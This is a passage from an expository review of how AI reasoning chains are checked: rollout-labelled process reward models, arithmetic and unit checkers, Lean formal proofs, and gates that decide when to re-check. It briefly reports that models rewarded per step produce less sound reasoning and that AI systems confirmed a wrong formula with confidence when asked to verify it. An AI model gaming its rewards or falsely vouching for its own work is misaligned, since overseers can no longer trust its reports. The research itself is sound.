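1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.1 and K = 8, the chance of a "correct" label is 57%. A slip that the model repairs one time in ten would get the label "correct" more often than not, and a correct step in a problem that the model solves one time in ten would get the label "wrong" 43% of the time. Sampling 32 continuations raises the chance of a "correct" label to 97% in both cases, which fixes most of the wrong labels on correct steps but also labels almost every such slip "correct".

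Developers can also compare each step's success rate with that of the previous step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which concerns tests that reveal faults in computer programs, describes such a rule. If the slip had followed a step with eight successes, its relative score would be 5/8, or about 0.63, so a cut-off of 0.7 would catch it. The ratio is undefined after a step with no successes, so the rule instead requires a success rate of at least 0.5 there. A valid step after an unrepaired setup error would still be labeled "wrong".

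The example assumes that the model repairs slips more often than wrong setups, which won't be true of every model. The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied often accepted a wrong sum when the final answer repeated it. If a model like that continued the solution, it might never reach the right answer, and the slip would correctly get the label "incorrect". A model that reasons at length may go back and repair wrong setups too, in which case both kinds of error would get the label "correct". Using a stronger model therefore leaves more errors labeled "correct" because it repairs them, while using a weaker one leaves more good steps labeled "incorrect" because it can't finish the problem.

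Published checks confirm that automatic labels are noisy, but they give little evidence about which kinds of error are mislabeled most often. In the study of program tests, researchers inspected 450 step labels and changed 46, or about 10%. The true rate could be higher, because reviewers may miss some wrong labels. The study doesn't report how many of the corrected labels concerned slips.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes an example whose label is probably wrong in the opposite way from the repaired slip. The problem gives the ratio of a circle's area to its circumference as 20 and asks for the radius. The third step, πr² / (2πr) = 20, is a valid setup but is labeled "false". All three PRMs in the comparison gave it a score of 1.00. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on Math-Shepherd, a dataset of roughly 400,000 solutions with rollout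 labels. If this label also came from rollouts, the correct setup may have been labeled "false" because the continuations kept making algebra slips after it.

Rollout labels should also become less reliable on harder problems, because wrong steps lead to right answers more often there. On Zheng and colleagues' test set, one PRM trained on Math-Shepherd had an F1 of 62.5 on grade-school problems and 7.7 on the hardest competition problems. Another's F1 fell only from 47.9 to 23.8. Both declines fit the explanation, but harder problems would be harder to check even for a PRM trained on perfect labels.

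### Other ways to make labels

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, avoid sampling continuations for each step. They train a model on final answers so that, after each step, it estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. They then compute

change = (confidence after the step − confidence before it) / confidence before it.

With a cut-off of −0.5, the method marks an error where confidence falls by at least half, and also labels all later steps wrong. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 (a change of about −0.63) counts as an error, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 (about −0.38) doesn't. The method may therefore miss a slip that solvers often repair, as rollouts can.

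To test the method, Lu and colleagues collected equations whose two sides had different values and checked whether the model's confidence fell at those errors. The cut-off of −0.5 gave a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.90. A cut-off of −0.9 raised precision to 0.94 and lowered recall to 0.80.

This test finds only calculation errors. AutoPSV's labels don't come from this test, so they may also cover other errors, but we can't tell from these results how well they mark setup or method errors.

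The training data in *Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has nearly the opposite bias. Zhu and colleagues made false steps by replacing a number on the left side of an equation, moving a later step forward, or inserting a step from another problem. In their example, the correct line is that Randy had 5 × 4 = 20 dollars left after lunch, and the altered line has 10 × 4 = 40. The new product is right, so the error is a wrong quantity. Such examples give a verifier practice at checking where the numbers came from but little at multiplying them.

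Zhu and colleagues ran a second round of training on steps written by a small Llama model. For each context, they took the step whose score from the first verifier fell most and treated it as false. This adds more natural errors, but it leaves out slips that the first verifier rated highly and can mislabel correct steps that it rated poorly.

Other developers have a language model write the labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains systems that search for information before answering, used QwQ-32B to label each step. On a sample of 50 solutions, its labels agreed with the researchers' 84% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was high for answers (a kappa of 0.82) and moderate for searches (0.52), but barely above zero for intermediate reasoning (0.12). The labellers had to judge whether a reasoning step added new and useful information, which is more subjective than whether it is correct. But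 a PRM needs good labels on such steps if it is to recognise a poor approach.

Proof-checking software can provide stricter labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a language in which a program can check every inference, and labels the step "incorrect" if Lean rejects the line. Such labels can cover both wrong sums and invalid inferences if the Lean line has the same meaning as the original step.

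But Lean can also reject a sound step for a trivial reason. One solution correctly used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean line gave the theorem's name in a form that the installed library didn't accept. The step was labeled "incorrect" because of "theorem misapplication". Checking a step that cites a theorem requires more library names than checking one that adds two numbers, so if failures like this are common, labels for method errors will be noisier than labels for slips.

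Lean-based labels also mark the first unjustified step as an error, even if the step is true. In their test set, Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A PRM trained on Lean-based labels will therefore flag some steps too early by Zheng and colleagues' standard. The number of early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379 at three successive points in one training run. *LeanPRM* suggests that the different standards explain most of the model's weaker results on that test set, but does not test this directly.

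Some developers decide in advance that slips matter less. Juneja, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *LM²*, trained a verifier to sort errors into types and used its verdicts to train another model, which splits problems into smaller questions. The penalty was 0.20 for misunderstanding a question and 0.15 for a conceptual or procedural mistake. It was 0.05 for a computational mistake, because an external tool can easily do the computation. When solving new problems, the system asks a new question after a conceptual mistake, but it does so after a computational mistake only in the first step, so it may leave other slips in place even when the verifier catches them.

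### Reading a solution backwards

Most PRMs score each step using only the problem and the steps before it, so they can't use evidence from later steps. Zhang and colleagues built BiPRM, which also reads the steps in reverse order. It gives each step two scores, one based on the problem and the earlier steps and the other on the problem and the later steps. A small added component sets the weight of each score.

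Zhang and colleagues describe three solutions in detail. The table shows the scores for the first real error in each. A score near 0 means the model judged the step wrong.

| Problem | Error | Forward | Backward | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for a sequence | Proposes 2n − 1 instead of 2ⁿ − 1 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Range of a quadratic function | Writes 4.5 for 3²/4 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
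| Radius of a circle | Drops a factor of 2 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The sequence begins 1, 3, 7, 15. The solver proposed the formula 2n − 1 and then wrote an invalid proof of it. Reading forward, the model scored every line of the proof at 0.99 or above. Reading backward, it scored the final formula first, with only the problem for comparison, and gave it 0.08. This is like checking the answer against the problem, where the formula gives 5 for the third term instead of 7.

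In the circle problem, the solver drops the 2 in going from πr² / (2πr) = 20 to r² / r = 20, and so gets r = 20 instead of 40. The backward reading scores r² / r = 20 before it reaches the earlier line containing the 2, and r² / r = 20 does lead to r = 20. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reading backward is more sensitive to overall coherence than to isolated arithmetic errors. The backward score for the final line was 0.01, so the model did score the answer as wrong, but it didn't show where the error was.

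Three chosen examples can't establish this pattern, and one of them goes against it. The backward reading was better than the forward one at catching the wrong value for 3²/4. The sequence example is also ambiguous. The solver had just noticed that adding 1 to each term gives a power of 2, which leads to the formula 2ⁿ − 1. Writing 2n − 1 could be a copying slip that lost the superscript, though Zhang and colleagues treat it as a false conjecture.

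There is better evidence that combining the two directions helps overall. On Zheng and colleagues' test set, combining them raised one small model's average F1 from 24.6 to 30.2. BiPRM also did better at choosing the best of several solutions than two forward models averaged, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Backward reading was more accurate on the early steps and forward reading on the late ones. Backward reading may therefore help with setup errors simply because they come early, but Zhang and colleagues don't report results by type of error.

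### What a right answer hides

Outcome supervision can penalise an error only if it changes the final answer. Uesato and colleagues measured how often solutions with correct answers still contain errors by having people check their steps. One model had learned only from a few worked examples and from rewards for correct answers. When an outcome-trained reward model chose among its solutions, 12.4% of those with correct answers had at least one wrong step. The rate was 3.5% for a second model, trained on full worked solutions, when a PRM chose among its solutions. With an outcome-trained reward model choosing instead, the second model's rate was 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from training on worked solutions.

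These rates are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4% is an average. Both raters found an error in 2.1% of the solutions, and at least one did in 22.8%. The models could also use a calculator, which probably removed many slips, so the remaining errors are a poor guide to how often a solution with a correct answer contains an arithmetic error.

On harder problems, solutions that reach the right answer are much more likely to contain errors. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had mathematics graduate students read solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but only 58 of the 146 solutions (39.7%) were sound throughout. None of the 13 solutions with right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems was sound.

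Across the whole set, which also included proofs, logical fallacies made up 59.8% of the main errors and guesses 34.1%. Calculation errors, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities together made up the remaining 6% or so. Slips probably show up less often partly because they tend to change the answer, but these models may also have made few of them.

One of the guessed solutions was to the problem of finding every whole number n for which (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. The solver worked out the product for n from 0 to 6, tried a few other values in a different way, and concluded that only n = 0 works. The products and the conclusion are correct, but the solution doesn't rule out larger values of n.

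Slips can also cancel out. In another problem, a spy station picks a new password each week from the three it didn't use the week before, and the solver must find the chance that password A comes up in week 7 if it was used in week 1. The solver calculates the answer week by week and correctly gets 61/243. It then checks the result with a general formula, which should be

1/4 − (9/4)(−1/3)ⁿ.

The solver writes a plus sign after the 1/4, then treats (−1/3)⁷ as positive when it is negative, so the second sign error cancels the first. Continuations sampled after the wrong formula would probably still give 61/243, since that number already appears in the text, and rollout labels would then not flag the slip either.

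A third solution, about a triangle, arrives at 5(x − 3)/(x − 5) and sets it equal to 3 in the next line. The right answer is 3, but it doesn't follow from the expression, which varies with x and is 7 when x is 10. The 3 may have been recalled or guessed rather than derived. Guo and colleagues class this step as a calculation error. The solution had already gone wrong several lines earlier, where the model used 0 instead of 4 for the height of one corner.

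Guo and colleagues also built a checker that judges each step separately, with a prompt that lists errors such as guessing and circular reasoning. They left calculation errors off the list because function calls can often deal with them. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the checker scored an F1 of 83.4 for finding unsound solutions, compared with 75.9 when the model judged the whole solution at once. The gain looks less impressive given that about 60% of the solutions to the 146 problems were unsound, so a checker that rejected all of them would score about 75 on those problems.

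Rewarding intermediate results doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on grade-school problems. One version earned a reward for each intermediate number that matched the reference solution, and another earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The first got 63.7% of the test problems right, and the second got 53.8%.

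On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of solutions from the model rewarded for each step were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model rewarded for final answers. The paper's abstract suggests the reverse, that rewarding each step made the reasoning more valid. The sample is small, and if the two sets of solutions are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +36 percentage points. But the result is plausible, because a reward for matching numbers doesn't depend on whether the text between them makes sense. The model rewarded for each step also wrote far more steps than it needed, which gave it more chances to contradict itself.

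## What calculators, code and formal proof checkers leave unchecked

Some developers of step checkers rely on software to find calculation errors, and it catches many that people and models overlook. But a calculator can check only the equations the solver wrote down, and a proof assistant can check only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. A solution can therefore pass the calculator's check with the wrong equation, or the proof assistant's with the wrong formal statement.

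### Recomputing each equation

An automatic arithmetic check evaluates both sides of each equation in a solution and flags the equation if they differ by more than rounding allows. In the shirt problem, it would flag 80 / 0.8 = 110 but pass 80 × 1.2 = 96, as a calculator would. Having the solver write code wouldn't catch the setup error either, since a program that multiplies 80 by 1.2 runs without an error and prints 96.

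The same check can handle algebra by substituting numbers for the variables. If a solver writes (a + b)² = a² + b², the program can try a = 1 and b = 2 and get 9 on one side and 5 on the other. An arithmetic check can therefore catch a method error if the invalid rule appears in the solution as an equation. It would catch the shirt error if the student wrote out the rule behind it, 0.8 × 1.2 × p = p, but few students would.

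*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a system that runs this check while a language model is still writing. It skips definitions and most equations to be solved, such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0. It also skips very short claims, so it might ignore lines as simple as those in the shirt problem. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

When a check fails, the system deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line and adds a sentence pointing out that the two sides differ. The model then has to redo the step on its own. The system intervenes at most three times per problem.

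The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each with the checker and five times without. They then applied the checker's rule to the unchecked answers to find which ones contained a detectable error.

| Model | Correct without checker | Correct with checker | Answers flagged | Gain among flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53–55% | 10.2 points |
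| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41–42% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 6.0 points |

Accuracy barely changed among answers without a flag, as expected if the gains come from the corrections. The models wrote only 6–7% more text. But the checker found a false equation in only 22–72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. The rest may contain errors in the prose, in an equation the checker couldn't evaluate, or in the choice of approach.

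Elimelech and colleagues don't report how often the checker flagged a correct equation. This can happen when an equation holds only under an assumption made elsewhere in the problem. For example, √(x²) = x is true when x is positive, but a program that tests x = −2 gets 2 on the left and −2 on the right.

Their figures imply that the rule flagged many correct answers. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, and the rule flagged at least 53% of all its answers. Even if the rule flagged every wrong answer, it must also have flagged about a quarter of the right ones. Since it flagged at most 72% of the wrong answers, it probably flagged over 40% of the right ones. Some of these flags may have been false alarms, and others may have marked real slips that the model later corrected or that didn't affect the result.

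The checker seems to have mainly repaired slips, judging by the problems on which it helped most. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model had solved in one, two or three of four other attempts, so it evidently had access to a workable method but didn't always carry it out correctly. The pattern was less clear for the other two models, and the study doesn't sort the errors by type.

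### What an arithmetic check misses in engineering

*EngTrace* gives a better estimate of how reliable such flags are. The benchmark generates problems from 150 templates in five branches of engineering, and each problem comes with a reference solution that includes every intermediate quantity. Its arithmetic check recomputes the calculations in a model's answer and flags any result that isn't a correct rounding. Engineers judged 189 of these flags and confirmed 171, so about one in ten was false.

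In a separate set of 300 solutions, engineers labelled every step, and 178 steps were wrong in solutions that had the right final answer. All but three of these were calculation slips, but the check found only 43% of the 178. It can't recompute a calculation that it can't read or that the solver didn't write down. Most of the slips it found were differences of less than 1%, and if it had ignored those, it would have found only 4% of the wrong steps.

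Three engineers also read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and chose the first label that applied from a list that ran from invented information to calculation errors. Calculation was the most common label for all four models and made up a majority of the labels for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B. The fourth model, gpt-oss-20b, had the most conceptual errors (invented information, wrong setups and wrong formulas). Conceptual errors were less common on easy problems than on harder ones.

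The labelling rule makes the high share of calculation errors more convincing. Calculation came last on the list, so an answer with both a wrong formula and a calculation error counted as conceptual. However, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B wrote their answers without extended reasoning. Turning it on raised GPT-5.4 mini's final-answer score from 85% to 97% and Gemma's from 87% to 94%. With reasoning on, calculation errors might make up a smaller share of the remaining errors.

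The researchers tested whether the checks could detect a wrong rule behind a right answer by altering 60 sound solutions so that one step misstated a rule, criterion or formula without changing any number. The automatic checks flagged none of them. Four language models then judged the altered steps one at a time, with the reference solution for comparison. They also judged steps from 60 other solutions in which the researchers had changed one digit of an intermediate result.

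| Judge model | Misstated rules caught | One-digit slips caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 22 of 60 | 52 of 60 |
| GPT-5 | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 16 of 51 | 43 of 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 60 | 43 of 60 |

None of the judges raised a false alarm on the original versions of these steps. All four caught far more slips than misstated rules, the reverse of the result in most tests with planted errors. The reference solution may explain part of the difference, because a judge can find a changed digit by comparing two numbers.

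The misstated rules are also unusual errors. One solution originally calculated the hydraulic radius of a channel, the area of the flowing water (A) divided by the length of channel wall it touches (P), as A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 metres. The altered step has P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 metres, which inverts the formula but still divides the correct numbers in the correct order. A judge who accepts this step has missed an error that matters if someone reuses the formula, but might still reject a solution that actually divided 7.5 by 6.48.

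### A calculator against a formula sheet

If calculators remove slips but leave method errors, a list of formulas should do the opposite. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) compared the two aids on heat-shield calculations for hypersonic vehicles. In one condition, a Python program did each arithmetic step for the model. In the other, the model received a one-page sheet of the benchmark's 20 most-used formulas.

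A language model with access to the reference solution graded each answer from 0 to 100 on eight qualities. The choice of formula counted for 20% of the grade and the accuracy of the calculation for 15%.

| Model | Aid | Change in grade | Final answers within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | – | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Calculator | +2.1 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Formula sheet | +2.3 | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | – | 33.3% |
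| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calculator | +2.7 | 38.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Formula sheet | +5.0 | 40.5% |

The calculator did not change the scores for choosing a formula, as expected. The sheet raised them by 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 2. Zheng, Qiao and Huang conclude that arithmetic accounts for only a small part of the models' errors and that the main difficulty is choosing the right formula.

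The results don't support this as strongly as the grades suggest. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, better formula choices contributed

(0.12 / 2) × 20 = 1.2 points

of the 5-point gain, and for GPT-5.2 they contributed 0.5 of the 2.3 points. Most of the benefit of the sheet therefore came through other qualities, such as using the right parameters or giving a physically plausible result. A correct formula may have improved those too, but the scores can't show this. In terms of final answers, GPT-5.2 gained more from the calculator than from the sheet.

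The comparison probably also used very few problems. The paper doesn't give the number, but all six percentages in the last column correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 42, a tenth of the full benchmark. If there were 42, each aid added one to three accurate answers, and repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order.

The researchers compared the grader with a human expert on 62 answers and estimate that its grades could be off by 3 to 5 points, about as much as the gains. A bias that affects every condition equally would cancel out, but a grader biased towards tidy solutions might give higher grades to answers that quote the formula sheet.

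The labels for types of error are even weaker evidence, because the grader's output was often cut off before it listed any errors. As a result, only 240 of GPT-5.2's 400 graded answers have a complete set of scores. Across the whole benchmark, the most common label was a wrong choice of formula, at about 18% of the total.

*EngTrace* includes a similar experiment on 450 problems. When given the governing equations, gpt-oss-20b scored 6.8 percentage points higher on final answers, partly because it left fewer answers blank. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by no more than 5 points. In another condition, those two models could use a Python interpreter, and their scores again changed by no more than 5 points. Claude Sonnet 5 used the interpreter on two thirds of the problems, but its score was already close to the maximum.

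Only the model with the most conceptual errors benefited from the equations, which fits the idea that missing knowledge causes method errors. In both experiments, though, the models given the aids were solving problems. To find out whether a formula sheet helps checkers notice a wrong formula in someone else's work, a researcher would have to give them the same aids and count the slips and method errors they missed.

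### Checking units and dimensions

A dimension check ignores the numbers in an equation and tracks what kind of quantity each term is, such as a length, a time or a pressure. Both sides must be the same kind of quantity, and so must any terms that are added together. This check can catch some wrong formulas that an arithmetic check would pass.

Checking units would catch the doorway error in the bedroom-painting problem, because adding the four sides gives a length, not an area. It would also catch the upside-down formula for the hydraulic radius. The correct formula divides an area by a length and gives a radius in metres, while the inverted one gives a quantity "per metre".

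A formula can have the right units and still be wrong. To find the stress carried by the grains in wet soil, engineers subtract the water pressure from the total stress. If the total stress is 100 kilopascals and the water pressure is 40, the grains carry 60. A solver who adds the two gets 140 kilopascals, and the result passes a dimension check because it is still a pressure. *EngTrace* used this error to test whether its human reviewers were paying attention.

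Dimension checks also pass any formula with a wrong numerical constant, such as ½ instead of ⅓ for the volume of a cone. In the shirt problem, $80 × 1.2 passes because it is in dollars, as the answer should be. The work of the student who misread 20% as $20 and wrote 80 + 20 would pass too, unless the program compared its units with those in the problem and found a percentage where the student had put dollars.

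Some checks cover only the unit of the final answer, and these are even weaker. On *TPS-CalcBench*, Gemini 3 Flash gave the right unit for 52.6% of the problems, but its number was within 10% of the right value for only 23.6%. So for at least 29% of the problems, it gave the right unit with a number off by 10% or more.

### Comparing final answers with tools

Comparing a final answer with a known correct one can require calculation, because a solver may give a formula when the reference is a decimal, or use different units. Simple matching programs can reject "2 × 2" when the reference is 4, and a language model may misjudge whether two long expressions are equal.

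In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to make these comparisons using a Python interpreter and a unit converter. Its verdicts were correct on 91.9% of cases in a difficult test set, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's much larger o3. On a set of science questions, the figures were 89.7% and 87.5%. These gains came from the tools and the training together.

After an initial round of training, the model was right in only 76.9% of the cases where it used a tool. The researchers then gave it extra reward for correct verdicts reached with a tool and penalized it for wrong verdicts reached without one. Its accuracy when using tools rose to 90.0%. A model may still write the wrong code for a comparison, or run the right code and misread the output, so an automatic calculation doesn't make the whole verdict reliable.

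Feng and colleagues designed the verifier to compare answers, not to check the steps that led to them. Using such a verifier to reward a model during training makes outcome supervision more accurate, but it still doesn't detect faulty methods that give the right answer.

### What a formal proof establishes

A proof assistant such as Lean is much stricter than any of these tools. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. If the kernel is sound, an accepted proof has no arithmetic slips, misapplied theorems or missing cases.

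The kernel does not check whether the theorem expresses what its author meant. Lean can verify that if p × 0.8 = 80, then p = 100, and that if p = 80 × 1.2, then p = 96. Both theorems are true, but only the one with 0.8 describes the price of the shirt before the discount. A setup error that would appear partway through an ordinary solution is now in the theorem statement, where Lean will not flag it.

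Errors in translating a statement into Lean can be subtle. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that looks right to a mathematician may mean something else there. An author may also include assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean will then accept a proof of the theorem even though nothing satisfies its assumptions.

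In a well-known case from late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of a version of Erdős problem 124. The problem, by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sums of powers of several whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, in which each power of each number may appear at most once. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

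In the version that Aristotle proved, the powers include 1, the zeroth power of every number, which makes the problem much easier. Let x be any power on the list. For each number d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), so all the powers below x together add up to at least x − 1. When the powers are listed in increasing order, each is therefore at most one more than the sum of those before it, so the sums reach every positive whole number.

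A harder version of the question is whether the sums reach every sufficiently large number when 1 is excluded and the starting numbers have no common factor. Without the ones, the sums leave gaps. With 3, 4 and 7, for example, no sum equals 5 or 6. The short argument no longer works, and Aristotle's proof didn't settle this version.

Lean correctly accepted the proof, because the easier statement is a theorem. Erdős had left out the restriction in some of his own papers, so the mismatch existed before the translation. A formal statement can therefore match the written problem closely and still differ from the question mathematicians wanted to answer.

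Translating problems into formal language is a common source of error. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that a model perfectly translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems into Isabelle, another proof assistant. Newer models do far better, but errors in the reference translations can make the newer results hard to interpret.

Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, examined a widely used set of competition problems written in both English and Lean. They had AI systems translate each English problem into Lean and then prove it, and gave credit only if the proved statement matched the original. The best published accuracies were 97% for translation and 69% for proving. If the two steps failed independently, about 67% of the problems should have passed both, but with the best combination of systems only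 about 36% did.

The researchers attribute much of the shortfall to the problem set, in which the English and Lean versions differed for more than half of the problems. Some of the Lean versions were simpler, so a system could prove them without being able to prove the original. After the researchers corrected both versions, the best combination reached 70%. Many teams had used the set, but the mismatches had gone largely unnoticed, perhaps because nothing looks wrong when a Lean statement compiles and has a proof.

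In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with formal proofs in Lean. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says that the results without a formal proof could contain errors.

A reader relying on one of the formalised results can let Lean check the individual inferences. They still need to compare the theorem and the definitions it uses with the claim in the manuscript, which requires knowledge of the field but usually involves far less text than the proof. For the other manuscripts, a reader also has to check the argument line by line, including any step where a correct calculation rests on a theorem that doesn't apply.

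## Checking AI reasoning chains with limited effort

Suppose an AI system produces 100 faulty reasoning chains, 60 with a single slip and 40 with a single method error. One checker catches 90% of the slips and 50% of the method errors, and another has these rates reversed. After either one runs, there is time for one more check, which will find half of the remaining errors of one kind. The table shows the errors each checker misses and how many of them the extra check would find.

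| Rates of the first checker | Slips left | Method errors left | Found by more recomputing | Found by a check of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of slips, 50% of method errors | 6 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| 50% of slips, 90% of method errors | 30 | 4 | 15 | 2 |

Method errors make up 77% of the errors left after the first checker, so the extra effort should go into checking methods. It should go into recomputing after the second checker, where 88% of the remaining errors are slips. Students checking their own statistics were closer to the first checker, while GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning was closer to the second.

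A developer therefore needs to know how often their own checker misses each kind of error made by their own solver. Twenty labelled errors of each kind would usually be enough to tell a 90% detection rate from a 50% one, but not to establish a ten-point gap.

### Matching the check to the error

The table applies five checks to three wrong solutions to the shirt problem, in which a 20% discount leaves a price of $80.

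| Check | 80 / 0.8 = 110 | 80 × 1.2 = 96 | 80 + 20 = 100 | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute each line | Caught | Passed | Passed | Very low |
| Put the answer back into the problem | Caught: 110 less 20% is 88 | Caught: 96 less 20% is 76.80 | Passed | Low |
| List the conditions and find where the solution uses each one | Passed | Caught | Caught | Moderate |
| Solve afresh by another route and compare answers | Caught | Caught, unless the misconception recurs | Passed | As much as solving |
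| Ask a domain expert | Usually caught | Usually caught | Usually caught | High |

Listing the conditions is the only one of the four lower-effort checks that catches the student's misreading of 20% as $20. In the problem, the discount is a percentage and applies to the original price, but no line of the student's solution uses either fact. The same check can also reveal an omitted condition if that condition appears in the problem statement.

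Starting with the quick checks makes sense because software can recompute the arithmetic, leaving people free to examine the plan. Proofs need different checks because they often have no numerical answer to put back into the problem. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a proof's argument by prompting a model to check that the objects in the proof are well defined and that the proof uses each cited result correctly, and to look for counterexamples.

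Solving a problem again works as a check only if the second attempt is independent of the first. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a case study of mathematical research, describes AI systems that gave a wrong formula with complete confidence and then confirmed it when the researchers asked them to verify it. Seeing earlier drafts may also make a critic too lenient. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), language-model agents work on open mathematical problems and critic models judge their proofs. On one problem, a critic that had followed the work accepted intermediate versions at seven points. A fresh critic rejected all of them, and human referees later judged the solution incomplete.

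Experts can also tell which gaps matter. On another problem, a critic in the same system accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the proof's references didn't establish. When the researchers later showed the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro, it partly identified the gap but rated the proof as needing only minor revisions. After it had seen a human solution, it rated the proof as needing major ones. The obstacle seems to have been missing knowledge of how the argument should go, as with a marker who doesn't remember the right formula.

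However, expert time is the scarcest resource. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that expert grading of proofs gives more nuanced verdicts than a binary check, but is subjective and must be repeated for every new system.

### Deciding when to check

Checking every answer can do harm as well as waste effort, because a checker that may change answers will sometimes change right ones. The effect of a check is

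change in accuracy = (share wrong × share of those fixed) − (share right × share of those spoiled).

If 95% of answers are already right, a check must correct wrong answers at least 19 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong to keep accuracy from falling.

In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small program called a gate to decide when an answer is worth checking. After Qwen3-4B, a small open model, attempts a problem, the gate estimates the chance that checking would turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the estimate is high enough, the model has to do at least two checks, such as rebuilding the equations, testing the units, substituting the answer back in or solving the problem another way. It should keep its answer if every check passes. The researchers trained the gate on 2,000 problems for which they had recorded the effect of checking.

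The table shows the results on competition mathematics (MATH500), grade-school problems (GSM8K) and everyday knowledge questions (CommonsenseQA). The last column gives the share of all answers that checking changed from right to wrong.

| Questions | Policy | Correct | Checked | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | No check | 59.0% | 0% | – |
| MATH500 | Check everything | 75.5% | 100% | 2.2% |
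| MATH500 | Let the gate decide | 76.3% | 48.2% | 1.0% |
| MATH500 | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | – |
| GSM8K | No check | 93.4% | 0% | – |
| GSM8K | Check everything | 93.4% | 100% | 1.25% |
| GSM8K | Let the gate decide | 94.5% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GSM8K | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 0% | – |
| CommonsenseQA | No check | 76.5% | 0% | – |
| CommonsenseQA | Check everything | 72.3% | 100% | 5.9% |

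On MATH500, checking everything fixed about 18.7% of the answers, while checking only what the gate selected fixed about 18.3%. Using the gate also reduced the share of spoiled answers by 1.2 percentage points. The resulting difference in accuracy is too small to be statistically reliable, but the reduction in spoiled answers is reliable. On CommonsenseQA, checking fixed under 2% of the answers and spoiled three times as many.

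Giving the solver a higher length limit for its first attempt worked about as well as the gate and used 28% fewer tokens in total on MATH500. This is because much of what the gate had detected was unfinished work. In the original runs, 45% of the MATH500 attempts had hit the length limit. On GSM8K, only 38 of 1,319 attempts had hit it, and checking everything raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6% but lowered accuracy on the finished attempts from 95.7% to 94.6%. A simple gate that used signs such as whether an attempt had hit the length limit, not the content of the solution, did almost as well as the best gate.

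The gate is therefore better at detecting incomplete solutions than wrong ones. Dip and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found that checking helped most with unfinished derivations and local errors in arithmetic or algebra. It didn't help when the first attempt and the check shared a misconception. They don't give counts for these categories, but a gate like this could save a lot of effort and still leave most method errors uncorrected.

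Another approach is to decide when a low-effort check needs backing up with a high-effort one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) presents an algorithm that limits how often the high-effort check would have disagreed when the system relies on the low-effort check alone. In tests on mathematics and puzzles, the algorithm met its target error rates with far fewer high-effort checks.

A single target error rate can hide a large gap in how well a checker catches different types of error. Suppose the 100 faulty chains in the opening illustration are part of a batch of 1,000, and the checker that is better at slips raises no false alarms. It accepts 926 chains, 26 of them faulty. This 2.8% error rate would meet a 3% target, even though the checker passed half of the method errors.

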